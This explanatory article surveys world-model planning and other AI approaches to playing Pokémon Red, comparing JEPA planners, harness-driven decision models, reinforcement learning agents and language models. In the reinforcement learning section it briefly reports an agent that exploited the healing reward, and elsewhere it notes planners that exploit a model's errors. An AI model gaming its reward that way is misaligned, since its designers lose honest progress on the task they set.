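The consistency check predicts the ending both directly and through an intermediate point, and penalises plans when the two predictions disagree. The third row shows that lengthening LeWM's steps alone does not work as well as the new design. Over seven random seeds, the improvement from LeWM to the basic fast version was similar, from 81.2 to 85.7 per cent.

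LeWM covers 50 environment steps in ten chained predictions, while the new model covers them in two. Over those steps, the new model's errors were lower throughout and grew more slowly. But the success rates come from LeWM's usual tests, where goals are only 25 steps away, so they don't measure performance on long tasks. *Fast-JEPA* (Chen, 2026) also predicts the outcomes of complete plans directly, and adds a plan aimed at the goal to guide the search. It averaged 96.5 per cent success on the same four tasks.

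stmonty could try this with the existing recordings. An average run of about 42 frames contains 28 overlapping pieces that are long enough to show a whole 14-press plan. With a limit of five presses per prediction, a plan would need three chained predictions instead of 14.

### More presses, more plans

Even with a perfect predictor, the planner would have more plans to search as they get longer. Each additional button press multiplies the number of possible plans by eight, so there are 4.4 trillion plans with 14 presses and about 2 × 10²⁵ with 28. *Fast LeWorldModel* lists this as its main remaining limitation, because it still searches with the cross-entropy method (CEM).

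CEM can find a good plan among an enormous number of possibilities if the cost function gives partly correct plans a lower cost than hopeless ones. Among 512 random plans, about one will start with any three particular presses, since 8³ = 512. If those three presses already lower the cost, the next round can build on them. If the cost only falls after ten correct presses, the first round has about a one in two million chance of containing a plan with all ten.

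Starting with better guesses also helps the search. Balestriero's LeWAM learns from recordings which actions to propose and uses the world model to choose among them. Compared with earlier JEPA models, it raised success on long tasks from 10.9 to 46.2 per cent and planned about 32 times faster. It needs recordings of sensible behaviour. Such a model would learn to propose pressing A in front of a ball from stmonty's clean routes, but the random wandering would teach it to propose random button presses.

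A larger search is also more likely to find plans that look good only because the model is wrong. The planner looks for the plan with the best predicted ending, so it may choose one of these. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes how planners can exploit a model's errors in this way and give a high rating to a plan that could never work in reality. Trying more plans is therefore not a safe remedy on its own.

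### What went wrong in Super Mario

LeMario, Bai's Super Mario model, shows that a network can predict well and still fail to reach distant goals. It was trained on 280 episodes of play and passed both the no-change and the shuffled-action checks. When the goal picture came from nearby, Mario finished within two pixels of the target in one case and within five in another, but he kept failing at the first major obstacle when the picture came from farther away. Bai concluded that the model had learned to predict the game but not how to make progress through it.

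The goal picture was part of the problem. Bai told readers online that Mario could stand in exactly the right place and still count as far from the goal because the timer, his animation or the enemies looked different. The latent includes whatever helps prediction, and the squared distance gives no extra weight to what matters for the task. A reader suggested steering by Mario's horizontal position alone, which a probe could read from the latent, but Bai thought the method would then no longer be reward-free.

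Bai also tried a series of intermediate goal pictures. Mario got farther, but Bai regarded this as a diagnostic test, because whoever picks the pictures has already worked out part of the solution. The test suggests that the predictor was good enough for short stretches and that the distance to the goal was a large part of the problem.

In *Pokémon Red*, the screen often does not show what the player has achieved, and a goal picture cannot specify an achievement that it does not show. Once the text about the new Pokémon closes, Oak's laboratory looks almost the same as before, except for a missing ball that took up about one per cent of the picture. Later, the player carries a parcel for the professor, but the ordinary map view looks identical with and without it. Campese and Moschitti treat the game as partially observable for this reason.

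### Measuring distance in time

Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, explain mathematically why latent distance becomes uninformative far from a goal. For two screens k steps apart in the same recording, the average squared distance between their latents is

D(k) = B(k) − 2q(k)

B(k) depends on how spread out the two latents are and on the difference between their averages. q(k) measures how much the two latents vary together. Screens close in time have much in common, so q is large and the distance is small. As k grows, the screens become less related, until q and the distance hardly change from one step to the next.

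Suppose, for example, that the latents match SIGReg's target, so B is 384, and that q starts at 192 and halves every five steps. Moving from five steps away to six then raises the average squared distance by about 25, while moving from 20 to 21 raises it by only 3, which would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between screens.

Yu and Ye checked this on recordings from a four-room maze. They compared pairs of screens one model step (five environment steps) apart, both roughly 100 environment steps from the goal. The screen nearer the goal had the lower cost in 50.3 per cent of pairs, about the same as chance.

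Their remedy is a small extra network that learns a new distance, d, from the order of frames in the recordings. Each training example has three screens from one recording: a starting screen, a near one from some time later and a far one from later still. The loss is

loss = max(0, 1 + d(start, near) − d(start, far))

The loss is zero when the far screen's distance is at least 1 greater than the near screen's. If the near screen has a distance of 3.0 and the far one 3.4, the loss is 0.6. The encoder and predictor are unchanged, and the addition has only 182,000 parameters. Nobody has to label success, so Bai's worry about losing reward-free training does not apply here.

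In the four-room maze, the new distance ranked the far-off pairs correctly 61.5 per cent of the time. Its ranking of any single pair is still unreliable, but it made planning much better. The table also includes H-JEPA, which plans at several time scales.

| Task | LeWM's distance | Yu and Ye's distance | Best H-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 18.0% | 58.7% | 73.3% |
| Robot arm and cube | 32.0% | 63.3% | 60.0% |
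| Four rooms | 40.7% | 78.7% | 96.0% |
| Block-pushing | 40.0% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

The average rose from 32.7 to 63.0 per cent. Yu and Ye also shortened the plans on the cube task, so not all of that gain comes from the distance. Success on the cube task fell to 4.0 per cent when the planner averaged the distance over all the predicted screens in the rollout instead of using only the ending, perhaps because the arm has to make preparatory movements that do not yet look like progress. The description page in Oak's laboratory could cause the same difficulty.

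The method would be harder to apply to *Pokémon Red* for two reasons. Yu and Ye's distance is always the same in both directions, but a player who can receive Squirtle in a few presses cannot give it back to the professor. Time can also be a poor measure of distance in stmonty's recordings, because a character that wanders at random for 20 presses may end up one square from where it began. The clean routes would be better training data.

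Other researchers change the latents themselves. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) mentions work on straightening the path that latents follow over time. If every step moved the latent by the same vector v, a screen k steps before the goal would be at a squared distance of k²‖v‖², and each step towards the goal would clearly lower the cost. This can't hold everywhere in a game, because walking left and then right brings back the same screen. *Progress-JEPA* trains a cost on the order of events, but plans with ordinary latent distance in tasks where physical contact matters most. *ProWorld* (2026) instead places latents in hyperbolic space, where volume grows much faster with distance than in ordinary space, and trains them to keep different futures apart.

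### Subgoals

A person would divide stmonty's extended task into walking to the professor, finishing the conversation and choosing a ball. Each part is short enough for the existing planner, and its goal is close enough for latent distance to be useful. Getting a program to find such subgoals by itself is hard.

Caselli and colleagues added this ability to LeWM without retraining its original parts. A second predictor works in large steps, each covering several actions. CEM searches over these large steps for a route to the goal, and the original planner then plans actions to reach the first waypoint on that route. This can make planning worse, as the block-pushing results show.

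| Planner | Goal 50 steps away | Goal 75 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM alone | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| Waypoints from an unrestricted search | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Waypoints from a search near recorded behaviour | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| The same, with all waypoints fixed at the start | 64.0% | 22.0% |

When Caselli and colleagues took the waypoints from real recordings, success at 50 steps was 73.3 per cent. The original planner could therefore reach good waypoints, but the unrestricted search was supplying bad ones because it exploited the model's errors. Compared with rollouts that used the recorded actions, the search's predicted first waypoint had about four times the error (0.347 against 0.081), while its predicted ending looked far better (0.011 against 0.216). Keeping the search close to recorded behaviour partly fixed this. Fixing all the waypoints in advance helped at 50 steps but not at 75,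 where the program needed to be able to correct its route.

H-JEPA, which trains a separate model for each time scale, did better on average in Yu and Ye's comparison, with 61.7 per cent success for three levels. On block-pushing, however, success fell as levels were added, from 45.3 per cent with two to 17.3 with three and 0.7 with four. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) adds trained networks that propose plans for H-JEPA, which raises success by up to 33 percentage points, but the four-level model still failed nearly all block-pushing attempts with every planner. Its top level predicts 40 steps at once, and a better search does not help if those predictions are wrong.

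For *Pokémon Red*, stmonty could supply the waypoints as screenshots. That would be a sensible way to reach the extended goal, but the planner would then be following a route that a person chose.

### Would a bigger network be enough?

stmonty's doubt about size seems well founded. A bigger network might predict more accurately, but it would still have to search the same number of plans, and its latents could still give distant goals a nearly flat cost. Maes and colleagues even found that enlarging LeWM's predictor lowered its success at block-pushing. Size may matter more in combination with other changes, since Caselli and colleagues point to stronger results from a waypoint planner built on the larger DINO-WM.

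The recordings are a more basic limit, because stmonty's 42,382 frames show one room, and the game has more than 200 maps, besides its battles and menus. Covering every map with the same number of frames would take at least 8.5 million frames, or about 200 gigabytes at one byte per pixel. A gaming PC could store that, but collecting the frames is harder. Random button presses from a save in the laboratory will almost never reach the later maps, so stmonty would need save states from all over the game or a program that can already play it.

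## How other programs have played Pokémon Red

Other programs have got much farther in *Pokémon Red* than choosing a starter, and some have finished it. Most of them had help that stmonty's planner lacked, so two programs that reach the same city may have solved very different problems. Much of that help comes from a harness, the ordinary software around a model that feeds it information or carries out its choices. For example, a harness can read the character's position from the console's memory or walk the character to a door. Programmers can also reward progress during training, and a language model may already know the route from text about the game.

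### Picking from a list

In September 2026, two developers separately finished the game using Jev, a model that chooses from a list of options. According to TecnoAndroid's *Pokémon Rosso completato da un’IA con l’aiuto di Claude Opus 5*, each option comes with some facts, and Jev returns the one it rates highest, with a measure of its confidence. Jev is not a language model, and it does not read the screen or write text. In Oak's laboratory, the options might be "take the left-hand ball", "talk to the rival" and "leave the building". Other software would then work out which buttons to press.

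Andrew Boyd, whose company Standard Agents sells a platform for building AI agents, announced on 17 September his attempt to beat the game with Jev, an AI decision model. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reported that Jev reached the Hall of Fame, where the game ends, on 23 September. When Jev got stuck, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 studied the game log and revised the harness, changing the facts and options that Jev received. The changelog grew to 474 entries, nearly all of which described an error and its fix.

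Some of Jev's errors were loops. It tried 53 times to walk through a closed entrance near the end of the game, and once used the same cave ladder 124 times in ten minutes. Opus cut the text sent to Jev by about two-thirds and replaced numbers with words. To curb the loops, the harness also began requesting a decision every six seconds instead of every second. Viewers could watch the game live and type suggestions, and useful ones were added to the options.

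Jev made the choices in this run, but Opus and the viewers kept improving the lists it chose from, so it is hard to tell how much Jev contributed to the success. One could test this by freezing the final harness and playing the whole game twice more, once with Jev choosing and once with random picks from each list. If the harness has removed most of the bad options, random picks might get far into the game.

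Christian Mathiesen, of the software company Frigade, used a harness that reads the game's memory, lists the actions allowed at that moment and lets Jev choose one. It also finds paths automatically, so Jev does not have to steer the character around tables and trees. The run took 37 hours and 40 minutes and cost $1.65. An earlier version, in which Jev had to choose the buttons itself, "never left Pallet Town", where the game begins.

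The same model made the choices in both of Mathiesen's versions, so the harness must account for most of the difference between them. Among other effects, a list of actions greatly reduces the number of choices needed to play the game. If each action stands for ten button presses and each list has five actions, a stretch of 140 presses takes 14 choices, with about six billion possible sequences. With eight buttons and no list, the number of possible sequences for the same stretch has 127 digits.

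A list can also contain knowledge of the game. On the web page for Mathiesen's *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, Professor Oak explains that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". The line introduces an advertisement for Frigade, which sells guides for software users, but it is also a fair description of the run. stmonty's planner had no guide. Like Mathiesen's first version, it chose individual buttons and never left Pallet Town, where Oak's laboratory is.

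### Rewards for progress

*Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, February 2025) describes an agent trained on the part of the game that ends with Cerulean City, the site of the second gym. That is about a fifth of the story. The agent chose among seven buttons, all but Select. The software held each button for eight frames and released it for 16, so the agent made one decision every 24 frames.

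The agent saw the current screen and the two before it, each at half resolution. It also received information that the screen leaves out: a map of the squares it had visited, the health and level of its Pokémon, and a record of the story events it had completed.

In the main experiments, the agent did not pick a starter. It began after the parcel errand with Squirtle, because the earlier tasks involve walking back over old ground. Four rewards then encouraged it to make progress:

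| What earned a reward | Amount |
|---|---|
| Completing an event, such as an important battle or a step in the story | 2 |
| Stepping on a new square | 0.005 |
| Regaining health | 2.5 times the fraction regained, added up over the party |
| Having stronger Pokémon | 0.5 per level up to a combined total of 22, then 0.125 per level |

One event earned the agent as much reward as 400 new squares. Without the reward for new squares, the agent reached none of the milestones. The lower reward rate above 22 levels discouraged the agent from fighting wild Pokémon endlessly to gain levels.

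The standard agent beat the first gym leader and reached the next cave, Mt. Moon, in 97 per cent of test runs, but it beat the second gym leader in only 27 per cent. A version that started with Bulbasaur reached Mt. Moon almost as often, in 94 per cent of runs, but never got to Cerulean City, because it had learned to exploit the reward for healing. The results also varied a lot between training runs.

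The agent had trouble with a short errand for a character called Bill, which takes three interactions in the right order inside his house. One version, which played with faster text and no battle animations, visited Bill in 71 per cent of runs but finished the errand in 19 per cent. The agent was also slow. People needed about 16,000 steps on average to reach Cerulean City, while an agent that completed 44 events had a budget of more than 100,000 steps.

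Training was still fragile a year later. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) describes agents that repeat the same few actions, open menus over and over or wander without making progress. Its system adds penalties and other safeguards against this behaviour, and gives rewards more often. It trains agents only to leave the player's house, reach the tall grass outside town and win the first battle against the rival, which comes right after the scene in which stmonty's planner picks a Pokémon.

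### Learning about the game before the rewards

Campese and Moschitti first trained a JEPA encoder to learn what the game looks like, without using rewards. They then froze the encoder and trained a policy on top of it with reinforcement learning.

Another version let reinforcement learning adjust the encoder. It earned much less reward from the unseen starting states, and its encoder lost information. The error of a simple probe that read the player's progress through the story rose 3.7-fold, and probes for the current map and the party's health got 5 to 68 per cent worse. Training for reward apparently overwrote knowledge that the encoder had gained from the recordings, which is a risk for anyone who wants to add rewards to a world model.

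The version that scored about the same as DreamerV3 had an encoder that started with the parameters of DINOv3, a large image model, whereas stmonty's model started from random parameters. That version's score is a total of rewards, which does not translate into badges or cities, so it cannot be compared with stmonty's 52 successes in 100 attempts.

PokeDreamer, the world model that compresses each screen into 32 numbers, comes closer to stmonty's design because it also has a planner. *PokeDreamer Checkpoints & Demos (v1)* includes a recording in which the planner walks the character around the map for 100 steps. The planner steers by the character's coordinates and current map rather than by the distance to a goal picture. A linear probe, trained with positions from the game's memory, reads the coordinates and map from the latent. A reader suggested a similar remedy to Bai for Super Mario.

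To limit the build-up of errors, PokeDreamer's training gradually replaces real latents with the network's own predictions. A second recording shows 30 predicted steps next to the real game. The project gives no success rates, so these recordings show only that the planner worked at least once.

### Language models

Claude Plays Pokémon, a live stream by Anthropic, made the game a familiar test for language models in early 2025. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, started it as a side project in 2024. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes the version that ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude wrote a paragraph of reasoning, pressed a button and looked at the game again. It could draw on some facts about the game, such as the order of the gym leaders, and an overlay helped it interpret the map. Hershey also let it read the game's memory because it often misread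 the screen.

Claude sometimes spent days in a forest near the start of the game. In one run it deliberately let all its Pokémon faint to escape from Mt. Moon, since the game then returns the player to a Pokémon Center. It then deleted its notes on the cave, wrongly believing it had found the way through. Another promising run ended because Claude did not realise it had to talk to Bill. Most of the reinforcement learning agents also failed to complete Bill's errand.

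According to Downing, Claude had still not finished *Pokémon Red* as of January 2026, even with the newer Opus 4.5 model. Other language models had finished Pokémon games, but with harnesses that gave them more help. *GameBoyWorlds* gives the example of Gemini Plays Pokémon, a stream built around Google's Gemini, whose harness reads from the game's memory which squares the character can walk on.

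The need for such a harness has since shrunk. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Pokémon Red* for a later console, using only screenshots and a minimal harness. Artvoice's *Fable 5 Is Anthropic's Most Capable AI Model Ever* explains that earlier Claude models needed maps, navigation aids and extra information about the game's state. The headline of *Así es Claude Fable* (Miranda, 2026) says that the model finished "sin ayuda" (without help). That is nearly true of the harness, but the model's training data almost certainly included text about the game.

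*GameBoyWorlds* compares well-known games with obscure ones to find out how much such reading helps. Leading language models gave nearly all the steps correctly when asked how to get through *Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Crystal*. GPT-5, for example, included the step of getting a drink from a vending machine on a department store roof in one city and giving it to the guards outside another, who then let the player pass. A person would normally have to discover this. The models gave less than 30 per cent of the steps correctly for *Pokémon Brown* and *Pokémon Prism*, two games made by fans.

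The difference also showed in play. *GameBoyWorlds* describes an agent that ran on Gemini-3.6-Flash and had software for navigation, maps and notes, but no access to the game's memory. On the first frame of *Pokémon Red*, it planned to meet Professor Oak by trying to leave town, as the game's opening requires. Within 100 rounds of planning and acting, it had chosen a starter, beaten the rival, walked to the next city and brought the professor's parcel back to the laboratory. It got stuck there because it lost track of what it had done and kept trying to choose another starter.

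In *Pokémon Brown*, the same agent visited the houses in the first town and talked to the people in them, but never found its first Pokémon, which was in the next town to the south. The two games differ in other ways, but the agent's prior knowledge of *Pokémon Red* clearly helped it a lot in that game.

*GameBoyWorlds* goes too far in concluding that even frontier models cannot play through games like Pokémon without human-built aids. Three months earlier, Fable 5 had finished *FireRed* with hardly any such aids, and the benchmark's tests used smaller, cheaper models such as Gemini-3.6-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku. The *FireRed* run does not show whether a stronger model could finish *Pokémon Brown*, which it would know far less about in advance.

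The table compares the main systems. "Reward" refers to any signal of success used to train the system on the game.

| System | Input | Choices | Prior knowledge | Reward | Help | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stmonty's world model | Screen | Buttons, 14 at a time | Recordings of one room | None | Scripted routes in the recordings; a save state beside the balls | A starter in 52 of 100 attempts |
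| Jev, run by Boyd | Facts about each option | Prepared options | Supplied by the harness | None reported | Claude Opus 5 and viewers | Finished the game |
| Jev, run by Mathiesen | Facts from game memory | Prepared options | A guide in the harness | None reported | Automatic pathfinding | Finished the game; with buttons instead of options, never left the first town |
| Reinforcement learning agent, 2025 | Screen, visited squares, health, levels and events | Buttons | None | Events, new squares, healing and levels | A start after the parcel errand, with Squirtle | Second gym leader beaten in 27% of runs |
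| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Screen and game memory | Buttons | Some facts about the game | None | Map overlay | Stuck at Bill's errand in one of its better runs |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash, 2026 | Screen | Buttons and navigation tools | Nearly every step of the story | None | Software for maps, notes and subgoals | Back in Oak's laboratory with the parcel |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Screen | Game controls | Probably most of the story | None | Minimal harness | Finished *FireRed*, the remake |

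### Measuring what a program learns for itself

Because the systems differ so much, how far a program gets in the game is a poor measure of what it has learned by playing. The short tasks in *GameBoyWorlds* are a better measure. Programs can practise in the five training games without a time limit, but they receive no demonstrations, instructions or game-specific rewards. The main score is how many more tasks a program completes after practice than before. Prior knowledge of *Pokémon Red* raises a language model's starting score but does not count as a gain.

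Before any practice, the best model tested, Gemini-3.6-Flash, completed an average of 49.3 per cent of the 500 tasks. Menus were relatively easy. Walking up to a person or object and interacting with it was much harder, because the models misjudged positions on the screen or pressed the button at the wrong moment. Opening a ball in Oak's laboratory is this kind of task unless the character is already standing in front of it.

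*GameBoyWorlds* then tests three ways of learning from practice, all with Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google that averaged 40.7 per cent before this training. In the first, the model invents tasks, attempts them and trains on the attempts it judges successful. Its average fell to 22.6 per cent, and its score on *Pokémon Red* fell from 38.8 to 8.2 per cent, probably because it often misjudged its attempts and so trained on failures.

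The second method rewards curiosity. The program turns each screen into a list of numbers by a fixed random calculation and compares it with the screens it has already seen:

reward = 1 − highest similarity to any earlier screen

A screen with a similarity of 0.95 to an earlier one earns a reward of only 0.05, while a new room or menu earns more. Later rounds of exploration start with the screens from earlier rounds already in the collection, so the program has to find different screens to earn a high reward. Gemma then writes a guide to the game based on the most rewarding stretches of play. In a detective game, for instance, it inferred that the player must select an eye icon before clicking on an object to inspect it.

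These guides raised the score on one Bomberman game from 72 to 88 per cent but lowered it on some other games, including *Pokémon Crystal*. The average score rose only from 40.7 to 41.5 per cent.

The third method uses a world model to predict, at each step, the next screen for every button. Gemma then presses the button whose predicted screen looks most helpful. With this method the average fell by 3.4 per cent, and the predictions were not accurate enough to be useful.

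This result does not rule out stmonty's approach, because the two kinds of world model perform different tasks. Those in *GameBoyWorlds* must generate a full image that a language model can interpret, and they predict only one button press ahead. In many situations the useful press changes almost nothing at first, so even perfect images might not show which button to choose. stmonty's model predicts latents over 14 presses and doesn't need to generate images. However, it covers only one room, while each of the benchmark's world models must cover an entire game.

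stmonty's model could not enter the benchmark as it stands. The rules allow only data from the program's own play, and the scripted routes contain a person's solution to the scene. Random wandering would be allowed, but random presses seldom reach a starter. The benchmark also states its tasks in words, such as "Fish for a Pokémon", whereas a planner like LeWorldModel's needs a picture of the goal. Such pictures may already exist, since *GameBoyWorlds* checks whether a task is complete by comparing frames. Giving them to the planner would make a fair test of its predictions, but it would also be a form of help that the other programs do not get.
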